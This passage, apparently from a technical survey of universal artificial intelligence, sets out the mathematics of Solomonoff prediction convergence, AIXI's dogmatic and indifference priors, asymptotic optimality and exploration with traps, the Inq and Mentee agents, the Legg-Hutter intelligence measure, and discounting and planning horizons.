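3. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0, the copy gives probability zero to a 1 and does not move that probability to the 0. The mixture therefore loses at least a fixed amount of probability at every such step.
4. The forecasts for 0 and 1 then add up to less than one by at least that amount, so they cannot both tend to 1/2.

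The full theorem is that even the probability given to the bit that occurs does not converge to 1/2. The proof is longer, and shows that if it did converge, parts of $\alpha$ could be described in fewer bits than randomness allows.

The theorem covers every mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures with lower semicomputable weights. The equivalence that Wood and colleagues proved implies that these mixtures include the $M$ of every universal machine, so changing the reference machine cannot help. The theorem does not cover the dominant semimeasures that are not mixtures, and Lattimore and Hutter left open whether one of those converges on every random sequence. It also does not directly cover the normalised universal prior, which is not lower semicomputable. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument and one of Lattimore and Hutter's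 from the fair coin to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition.

The exceptional sequences still have total probability zero, so they should not worry someone forecasting real coin flips. A stricter definition of randomness also excludes them. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2011 result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal prior converges on sequences that are random even for tests that can consult the halting problem. The sequence $\alpha$ is not one of these, since anyone who could solve the halting problem could compute it. The negative result does, however, remove a reason for preferring one universal prior to another.

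### Changing the class of hypotheses

Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor, $W$, that does converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable distribution. It mixes only hypotheses that either never lose probability or lose almost none up to some length and then assign probability zero to all longer sequences. Hypotheses of the second kind therefore drop out once the data exceed that length. $W$ is lower semicomputable, but it is not universal, because it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

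No one knows how fast $W$ converges on an individual sequence. The proof of convergence uses $D$, a mixture of all computable distributions, and shows that $W$ approaches $D$ and that $D$ approaches the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is the 1,000th hypothesis on the list. Ignoring constant factors, the expected total error is at most about 7 for $M$ and about 700 for $W$. But on an individual random sequence, the bound on the distance between $D$ and the true distribution contains a factor of $2^{1000}$, and Hutter and Muchnik found no rate for the convergence of $W$ to $D$. They also left open whether the ratio of $D$'s forecasts to the true probabilities tends to one.

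The set of hypotheses can also affect whether a mixture's predictions converge. Hutter studied mixtures of biased coins. He called a sequence random for a coin if the probability the mixture assigns to the sequence so far never exceeds the coin's by more than a fixed factor. He proved that the mixture's predictions converge to the coin's on all such sequences if the class has a bias between any two numbers from 0 to 1, and that they fail to converge on some if the class has gaps.

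Suppose the class contains only two coins, which land 1 with probability 1/3 and 2/3, and the data is the sequence 010101.... The two coins assign the data equal probability after every pair of bits. Each coin's probability stays within a constant factor of the mixture's, so the sequence counts as random for both. Yet the mixture's forecast of a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 4/9, and never approaches 1/3 or 2/3. Adding a fair coin to the class removes the problem, because it soon assigns the data a much higher probability than the other two do, and the sequence no longer counts as random for either of them. Hutter suggested that denseness might also explain convergence in more general classes.

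### A prior that AIXI never tests

All the failures so far affect predictors and are either temporary or confined to sequences of probability zero. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI fail permanently in ordinary environments. With rewards between 0 and 1, such a prior exists for any computable policy $\pi$, however bad.

1. Start with any universal mixture of environments, $\xi$, and define a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ behaves exactly like $\xi$. From the first action that departs from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
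2. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and combine the two:
$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$
Because $\xi'$ still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, it is a universal mixture too.
3. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation and reward the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their relative weights, and $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ forever.
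4. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects 0 from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$. The value of departing is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
5. So whenever the expected value of following $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$, following it is the only optimal action.

Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.01$, lever A gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, lever B gives 1, and $\pi$ always pulls A. Once AIXI has learned A's reward, it values A at about 0.02 and B at less than 0.01, so it never pulls B. Its forecasts about A are accurate, and it never gets evidence that its estimate of B is too low. Similarly, if AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI can do worse than an agent that guesses at random.

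The same change of prior would hardly affect a predictor. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\xi'$ is everywhere at least 1/200 of $\xi$, which adds fewer than eight bits to the predictor's total surprise. The agent's loss has no such limit, because the agent avoids the one action that would show the prior to be wrong. For any fixed lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal prior, which undermines the usual claims that AIXI is optimal.

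Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind this prior as unnatural, but a rule that excludes it is hard to find. Requiring short translators in both directions between a machine and an agreed reference machine would be circular, like the rule proposed for excluding the grue machine. Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that it would also be too lenient. Running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or about seven when $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. All three descriptions can be short, so a dogmatic machine whose policy $\pi$ is "always do nothing" would probably pass.

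The rule works better against another of their examples, the "indifference prior". For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps, the machine reads $m$ random bits before its program and swaps the agent's two actions at each step whose bit is 1. Whatever the agent does, the simulated world receives a sequence of fair coin flips, so every policy has the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This takes a translator of $m$ bits, which is long when the agent's lifetime is long.

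### Can a short run of experience undo a bad machine?

If no machine is best, well-chosen data might be enough to correct a bad one. Wyeth asks whether a short sequence of observations could do this, and whether a good curriculum could do the same for AIXI.

For prediction, Young's average over machines gives a partial answer. It learns from a collection of separate sequences, such as documents, by raising the weight of machines that predict them well, and Young shows that this amounts to replacing the reference machine. If the true source of the documents starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the average over machines has at most 100 bits more total surprise than the source, or at most 0.1 bits per document on average over 1,000 documents. The correction can also be much quicker. A machine that starts with $2^{-100}$ times the weight of another catches up after ten documents if it gives each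 of them $2^{10}$ times the probability that the other does. But such documents need not exist for every pair of machines, so Wyeth's question remains open even for predictors.

No amount of experience gained by following $\pi$ will weaken a dogmatic prior, but a single forced departure from $\pi$ can overturn it. If a teacher makes the agent pull lever B and the agent receives any reward above 0, all the weight passes to $\xi$, because $\nu$ gave that outcome probability zero. A teacher who controls only the rewards could lower those for following $\pi$ until the agent has little to lose by trying something else. Other bad priors would be harder to correct. If $\nu$ delayed the ruin until a thousand steps after the first departure, the teacher would have to keep the agent away from $\pi$ for all of that time, and nobody has a general method for determining how long the teacher must intervene.

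## In what sense can a learning agent be optimal?

Even with a sensible prior, an agent may have to make an irreversible choice before it can learn which option is better, a difficulty that a predictor does not face. For example, an agent might be in a room with two doors, where one leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0. It cannot come back through either door, and nothing in the room shows which is which. An agent that takes the left door gets the worst possible result in one of the two possible worlds, and so does an agent that takes the right. Tossing a coin gives an expected reward of 1/2 per step in both worlds. The agent learns which world it is in immediately after choosing, when it can no longer switch doors.

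A forecaster who knows only that a sequence is either all ones or all zeros may get the first bit wrong but will get every later bit right. The wrong forecast causes a loss only once, while a wrong action can reduce an agent's reward at every later step.

The usual measure of this loss is regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for the actual world minus the agent's own. In the two-door room, an agent that tosses a coin has a regret of $m/2$ after $m$ steps. Ideally, regret would grow more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per step went to zero. But *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) points out that no agent can guarantee this in general environments, because it may fall into a trap.

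### Two standards that exclude too little

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward under its own prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. An agent that gives probability 0.6 to the left door being the good one is also Bayes-optimal when it picks that door, even if the door leads to a trap. Dogmatic priors can make almost any computable policy look good by this standard, so Bayes-optimality means little unless the prior is justified.

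Pareto optimality is defined without a prior, which made it seem more objective, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that includes all the environments AIXI considers. Suppose another policy did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

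### Catching up with the best policy

Other standards give the agent time to learn. $V^*_\mu(h)$ is the best value that any policy can attain in the true environment $\mu$ after history $h$. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if the gap between its value and $V^*_\mu$ tends to zero along every infinite history, including histories the policy would never produce. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-mixture agent is too.

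Self-optimising policies exist, for example, for ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. But no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem does not show that AIXI is self-optimising in that class.

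Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards that look only at the histories the agent actually produces. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\ \to\ 0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\Big]\ \to\ 0$$

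For randomised agents or environments, the convergence must occur with probability one. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of the agent's time they take up tends to zero.

Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. Every action behind the bad door gives a reward of 0, so an agent that has walked into the trap counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter disliked this, but it seemed unavoidable to them for learning in worlds with traps.

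Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of this. Lever A always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever B gives either 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B giving 0 forever and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to B giving 1 from step $i$ onwards, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

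At step 0, B gives a reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling A, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores at first. If it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will never give a reward is 102/103. One more try loses 0.05 if B gives nothing, and the chance of a gain is at most 1/103, so the agent goes back to A. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so these odds never change and the agent never tries B again. If B starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will get 1/2 per step forever when it could have had 1.

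### A deterministic agent cannot explore enough

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose again that A gives a reward of 1/2, B gives a reward of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent about to pull B three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, compared with 0.5 if it always pulled A. If it kept making such runs forever, its value would not converge to the optimal value. So there must be a step $T$ after which a strongly asymptotically optimal agent never pulls B three times in a row.

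Now take a second world that is the same as the first except that, after step $T$, the third consecutive pull of B and every later pull of B pay 1. The agent is deterministic, so it acts exactly as it did in the first world and never discovers the change. It gets at most 0.5 when it could have had 0.81.

Weak asymptotic optimality is possible, at least with this kind of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a fixed list of deterministic environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step $t$ it also has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. With natural logarithms, it takes only about 100 exploratory steps on average in the first million.

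These random bursts are enough to stop the agent from doing persistently worse than the best policy. The agent only moves down its list and never moves past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model. If acting on this model kept giving worse results than the best policy, one of the bursts would sooner or later happen to copy the best policy for long enough to contradict the model, and the agent would drop it.

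In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter asked whether the Bayes-mixture agent succeeds whenever some policy does. It does if success means self-optimisation, but not if it means weak asymptotic optimality, because another agent achieves that where AIXI, a Bayes-mixture agent, fails.

No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof is similar to Putnam's argument against computable predictors. Anyone who has the policy's program can use it to construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes.

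### Randomised agents

A randomised agent can avoid the two-lever problem because it can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring tends to zero. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions listed the strong version as impossible, but the theorem it cited covers only deterministic policies.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, is one way to randomise. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as though that environment were the true one. It draws again after one effective horizon, the number of steps that carries nearly all of the discount weight. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the expected gap between its value and the best attainable value tends to zero. The true environment keeps some probability under the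 agent's beliefs, so the agent continues to draw it and try the policy that is best in it. If another environment wrongly implies that a different policy would earn more, the agent will discover the error when it draws that environment and follows that policy.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and that a treasure, if it exists, is two steps away, with no reward for either step. There is no treasure, but the agent can never rule out that one has just appeared. Every so often it samples a world with the treasure and takes the first step. Turning back would now be best, but the agent is still following the world it sampled, so it takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the best attainable, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether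 Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers list it as weakly asymptotically optimal.

They also showed that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than time, if the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets some mild conditions. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved badly so far can switch to the best policy and regain nearly all the value it would otherwise have had. However, an agent can have sublinear regret without being asymptotically optimal in mean. For example, an agent that pulls a worthless lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes just 20 such pulls in a million steps, but its value drops by at least a fixed amount every time.

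The first agent with a proof of strong asymptotic optimality was Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced. Most of the time Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Otherwise it follows an "expedition", a plan for the next $m$ steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The measure of learning is the information gain $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$, the expected change in the agent's beliefs. At each step, Inq follows a given $m$-step expedition with probability

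$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities for all expeditions from adding up to more than one.

Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq does not commit itself in advance. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three separate times, which has a probability of at most $(1/36)^3$, or about one in 47,000. An agent that committed itself to long expeditions would complete them more often, but its value would drop each time it started one.

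The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, under which the agent has only a finite amount to learn. The information gain of every expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once Inq would learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, it must already predict accurately what would follow from any course of action over any fixed number of steps. Its reward-seeking choices are then nearly optimal. The argument requires that the agent not plan ever further ahead as it ages.

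In experiments, a computable approximation of Inq searched square grids for a cell that gave a reward three-quarters of the time. Averaged over 50 runs on a $10\times10$ grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. On a $20\times20$ grid, Inq and BayesExp both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often sampled a world where the reward was farther away than the six steps it could plan ahead, and then moved at random. Grids like these test only how well an agent visits new cells, and contain no traps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, have since proved nearly as strong a guarantee for AIQI, an agent that predicts its own returns without modelling the environment.

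### The price of trying everything

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing unlikely possibilities, and some of the tests may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes every possible event either happen or become inaccessible, assuming that the agent's value does not approach the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption). If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so confined that it can no longer destroy itself.

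The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it pressed a red button only finitely many times. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more press. An agent that never pressed again would stay far from optimal in that world, but strong asymptotic optimality requires it to approach optimal performance in every computable world. So the agent presses the button infinitely often if it can, and the same holds for any computable sequence of actions. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 presses. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. All the agents they review, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

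The theorem undermines asymptotic optimality as a goal, although it does not establish when the disaster will come, and an agent that explores less and less might last a long time. John Aslanides, in *AIXIjs* (2017), had already advised taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because it requires an agent to explore boldly enough to fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues think that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is reasonable in a dangerous world. Ordinary reinforcement learning theory mostly avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can undo every mistake.

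Even without traps, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a set of worlds in which one safe lever always gives a reward slightly below 1. In each world, exactly one of the many other levers gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Suppose the safe lever gives 0.999 and there are 1,000 others. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever and loses about 1 unit of reward in 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units or more.

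Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. They proved that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers to it. The proof requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's policy and that its horizon stay bounded. The mentor need not be especially good at the task, and in a simple test world with a trap, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's safety comes entirely from the mentor, who must avoid dangerous actions but need not be able to recognise them. The guarantee is also weaker than asymptotic optimality, since it only ensures that Mentee does at least as well as a mentor who may be poor.

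### Smaller classes of environments

None of these guarantees for the universal class includes a bound on how long convergence takes. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes this large. Sample-complexity bounds, which limit the number of steps at which an agent falls short of optimal by more than a given amount, require a smaller class.

The simplest case is a finite list of $N$ deterministic environments that includes the true one. Sunehag and Hutter, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), studied agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis still in play. Suppose that such an agent picks the environment that promises the most and follows its best policy until something contradicts it. If no contradiction comes within $H$ steps, the agent has received exactly what the hypothesis promised over those steps, and the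 true environment cannot have offered more overall. So the agent can fall seriously short only during the $H$ steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list, which limits the number of bad steps to

$$(N-1)\,H$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.01 requires $H=44$. The bound is then just under 44,000 steps for 1,000 environments, and infinite for the infinite universal class. The agent may still enter a trap, because the bound again compares its performance with the best attainable from its current situation.

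Sunehag and Hutter proved asymptotic optimality for finite classes of environments and for compact infinite classes, which finitely many environments can approximate to any desired accuracy. Other restrictions make it possible to bound regret itself. For $K$ levers with fixed but unknown odds, the unavoidable worst-case regret over $T$ pulls is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, and Thompson sampling attains this rate. Ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 units for 10 levers and a million pulls, or 0.3 per cent of the largest possible total. Kosoy proved that in worlds with finitely many states, an agent can keep its regret finite despite traps if a mentor always has some chance of taking the best action.

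### Does AIXI predict as well as Solomonoff's method?

Hutter asked in 2009 what happens when the agent's task is prediction and it gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If AIXI knew that its guesses had no effect on the data, it would maximise both the present reward and the total by guessing the likelier bit at each step, just as a forecaster who uses the universal prior would. But AIXI's mixture also contains worlds in which a guess changes what happens later, and a dogmatic prior can give those worlds so much weight that AIXI keeps guessing only one bit in three correctly.

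The threat behind such a prior fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, and Hutter proved in his 2005 book that AIXI then succeeds at sequence prediction. An agent that looks far ahead expects an average reward of 1/3 from a policy that gets every third bit right, which is too much to risk. An agent that looks one step ahead judges each guess separately, so when it expects the policy's guess to be wrong, it gives up almost no expected reward by departing from the policy. The first correct guess it makes this way shows that the threat was false. Whether a more far-sighted AIXI predicts well depends on the reference machine, and nobody has identified a natural class of machines on which it always does.

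### Scoring agents by their average performance

An agent that cannot do well everywhere might still do well on average. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is its value in a universal mixture of environments, measured at the start of the agent's life. AIXI maximises value in its own mixture by definition, so it has the highest possible score if the measure uses that mixture. An agent that uses AIXI's method to minimise reward has the lowest score. With values scaled between 0 and 1, no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because the mixture includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

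A computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by copying enough of AIXI's early actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, copying the first 44 gets it within 0.01. But someone would have to know those actions, and a lookup table of them would need about 18 trillion entries even if there were only two possible percepts.

Leike and Hutter showed that the score depends heavily on the reference machine. They describe a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a world where the agent's first action fixes its reward forever, at 1 for one action and 0 for the other. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001. By choosing the machine, one can give nearly the top score to any computable policy, including one that does nothing, or nearly the bottom score to a given version of AIXI. They conclude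 that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence, but that description depends on a choice of reference machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. The weights also give oddly little credit for any particular skill. If a chess-playing opponent takes 1,000 bits to describe, learning to beat that opponent adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score, so a high score requires competence across many environments.

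*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) investigated whether the measure could serve as a practical test of real agents. A program can only approach the exact score in the limit, so a test has to estimate it. One approach is to draw random programs as environments, run the agent in each for a limited time, and average the rewards. Separating two agents whose scores differ by 0.01 could take tens of thousands of programs. The time limit also excludes slow environments, and no general method can determine their total weight in the measure.

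*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) extends the comparison from AI algorithms to people. In both kinds of test, someone must choose the language for writing the environments, and a different choice can change the ranking. Legg and Veness also proposed partly constraining this choice by using a prior symmetric enough that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. This rules out languages that favour high or low rewards overall, but leaves many others.

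## How far ahead should the agent look?

AIXI's original formula adds up rewards until a final step $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime. Without a final step, totals may be infinite and impossible to compare. For example, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1 at every hundredth step both add up to infinity. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the choice of how far to look ahead is the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

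### Fixed, infinite and moving lifetimes

A fixed lifetime works as the planning horizon if the designers know how long the agent will run. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that they often don't know, because how long people let a system run may depend on how well it performs. A finite lifetime also makes it impossible to study what the agent learns in the limit.

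Letting the lifetime $m$ grow to infinity can leave the agent with no reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is $1-1/k$ if it does so at step $k$. With a lifetime of 100 steps, the best plan is to wait until step 100 and collect 0.99. For every $m$ the best plan is to wait until step $m$, so in the limit the agent waits forever and gets nothing. The agent could instead maximise its long-run average reward, but that average may not exist. If rewards come in runs of doubling length (1, 00, 1111 and so on), the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

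A third option is a moving window, in which the agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, as many chess programs do. Suppose the agent with the button has a window of two steps. At every step, pressing the button at the next step yields slightly more reward than pressing it now, so the agent always plans to press it next and never does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use almost the same example, and add that such failures seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay like this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes the failure to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

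### The effective horizon

The usual solution is to discount rewards, using weights $\gamma_k$ with a finite sum. The agent then has no last step, but it has an effective horizon, the number of steps that carries all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon):=\min\Big\{h:\frac{\Gamma_{t+h}}{\Gamma_t}\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

For geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t$ is simply $\gamma^h$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon is

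$$H=\Big\lceil\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99}\Big\rceil=459$$

At every age, half of the weight falls within the next 69 steps. An agent with this discount presses the button at step 10 or 11, which are equally good, and collects about 0.9.

Hutter objected in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that geometric discounting "is no real solution", because it reintroduces an arbitrary time scale. Suppose a project gives no reward for 1,000 steps and then a reward of 1 at every step forever. At $\gamma=0.99$ its value is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the agent would prefer a reward of 0.001 at every step. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, a long enough delay leads to the same choice.

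### Discounts that make an agent change its mind

Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. Economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, one form of which divides a reward by one plus the delay. Suppose an agent with this discount can have 10 units at step 5 or 14 units at step 6.

| Viewed from | 10 units at step 5 | 14 units at step 6 | Preferred |
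|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 14/7 = 2.0 | 14 units |
| Step 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 14/4 = 3.5 | 14 units |
| Step 4 | 10/2 = 5 | 14/3 = 4.67 | 10 units |
| Step 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 14/2 = 7 | 10 units |

The agent learns nothing new along the way, but at step 4 it abandons its plan.

Lattimore and Hutter found exactly which discounts prevent this. They let the weights depend on the agent's age, writing $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

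$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In other words, as the agent ages, the remaining weights can all be rescaled by the same factor, but their proportions must stay the same. Rescaling does not change which policy is best. If the proportions change, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. In the example, a unit of reward at step 5 counts 1.17 times as much as a unit at step 6 when viewed from step 0, and twice as much when viewed from step 5. The ratio of the two rewards, 1.4, lies between these numbers, so the preference reverses.

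If the weight depends only on the delay, only geometric discounting satisfies the condition, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But any list of weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots$ fixed to particular steps also satisfies it, including the weights for a fixed lifetime.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that the loss from changes of plan, judged by the agent's original discount weights, is at most about the total change in the weights over time. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a consistent discount far enough ahead. But small changes at every step can add up, and the loss can come close to the bound.

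An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose it can take 4 units now, which it values at 8, or take 1 unit now and leave a choice for the next step. By its present weights, one option at that step would bring the total value to 9 and the other to 5. If its next self will prefer the second option, the agent should take the 4 units now. Lattimore and Hutter proved that there is always a policy that no single self would want to deviate from, but there may be several. In a version of the button problem with a two-step window, one such policy presses at odd steps and another at even steps, and the selves have no obvious way to agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent discounts.

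### Looking further ahead with age

Hutter recommends weights close to $\gamma_k=1/k^2$. Using $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$ is easier because the weight remaining at step $k$ is exactly $1/k$. An agent of age $k$ has half of its remaining weight in the next $k$ steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older without changing its mind. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ rarely plan for more than about the next $k$ years. The table below gives approximate horizons at step 1,000 for several consistent discounts.

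| Discount weights | Steps carrying half the weight | Steps carrying 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 10,000 steps | 4,500 | 8,900 |
| $0.99^k$ | 69 | 459 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| $k^{-1.5}$ | 3,000 | 10 million |

Growing horizons also connect discounting with average reward. Hutter proved that, for any discount whose weights never increase, the long-run average reward and the limit of the discounted value are equal if both exist. With weights that fall as a power of $k$, each limit exists whenever the other does. With geometric discounting, the average can converge when the discounted value does not. For example, if rewards come in runs of slowly increasing length (1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on), the average tends to 1/2, but the geometric value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become longer than the agent's horizon.

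A longer horizon makes exploration more worthwhile. The agent in the earlier example can pull a lever that gives a reward of 1/2 or test another that may one day start to give 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it never tested again after a failed test at step 100. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, a test at step $t$ reduces the weighted reward by at most half of that step's weight, which is a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the total remaining weight. Meanwhile, the chance that the second lever has started to give 1 since the last test rises towards 1/103. From step 204 onwards, one more test is better than never testing again.

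In the class of all computable environments, however, a growing horizon makes asymptotic optimality harder to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved in their paper on asymptotic optimality that, with weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not it is computable. Suppose that lever A pays 1/2 and lever B pays 1/4, but in some worlds B starts to pay 1 after the agent has pulled it at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. Such a run is worth making if it works, because the agent's horizon is long enough to include the higher reward that follows. To detect every such world, the agent would have to keep making these runs forever. But each run takes up half of the agent's life so far, so the agent's average value would repeatedly fall at least 1/64 below the best possible. The agent must therefore eventually stop making these runs, and it then misses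 a world where one would have succeeded.

With geometric discounting, the horizon is the same at every age. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores in bursts whose length grows only as fast as $\log t$, so the bursts eventually last longer than the horizon for any required accuracy, yet they take up a share of its time that shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than $\log t$, and their negative result to extend to computable discounts whose horizons grow at least in proportion to $t$. Neither conjecture covers the growth rates in between. The stronger guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for the randomised agent Inq also requires a bounded horizon.

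Changing the horizon does not make AIXI optimal. The proof that AIXI can be suboptimal also holds for agents with an infinite horizon and for every fixed prior, as Orseau showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. In a later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau studied agents that use a computable rule to set how far ahead they plan, and argued that the suboptimal behaviour is still the most rational available.

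### Do long-range forecasts converge?

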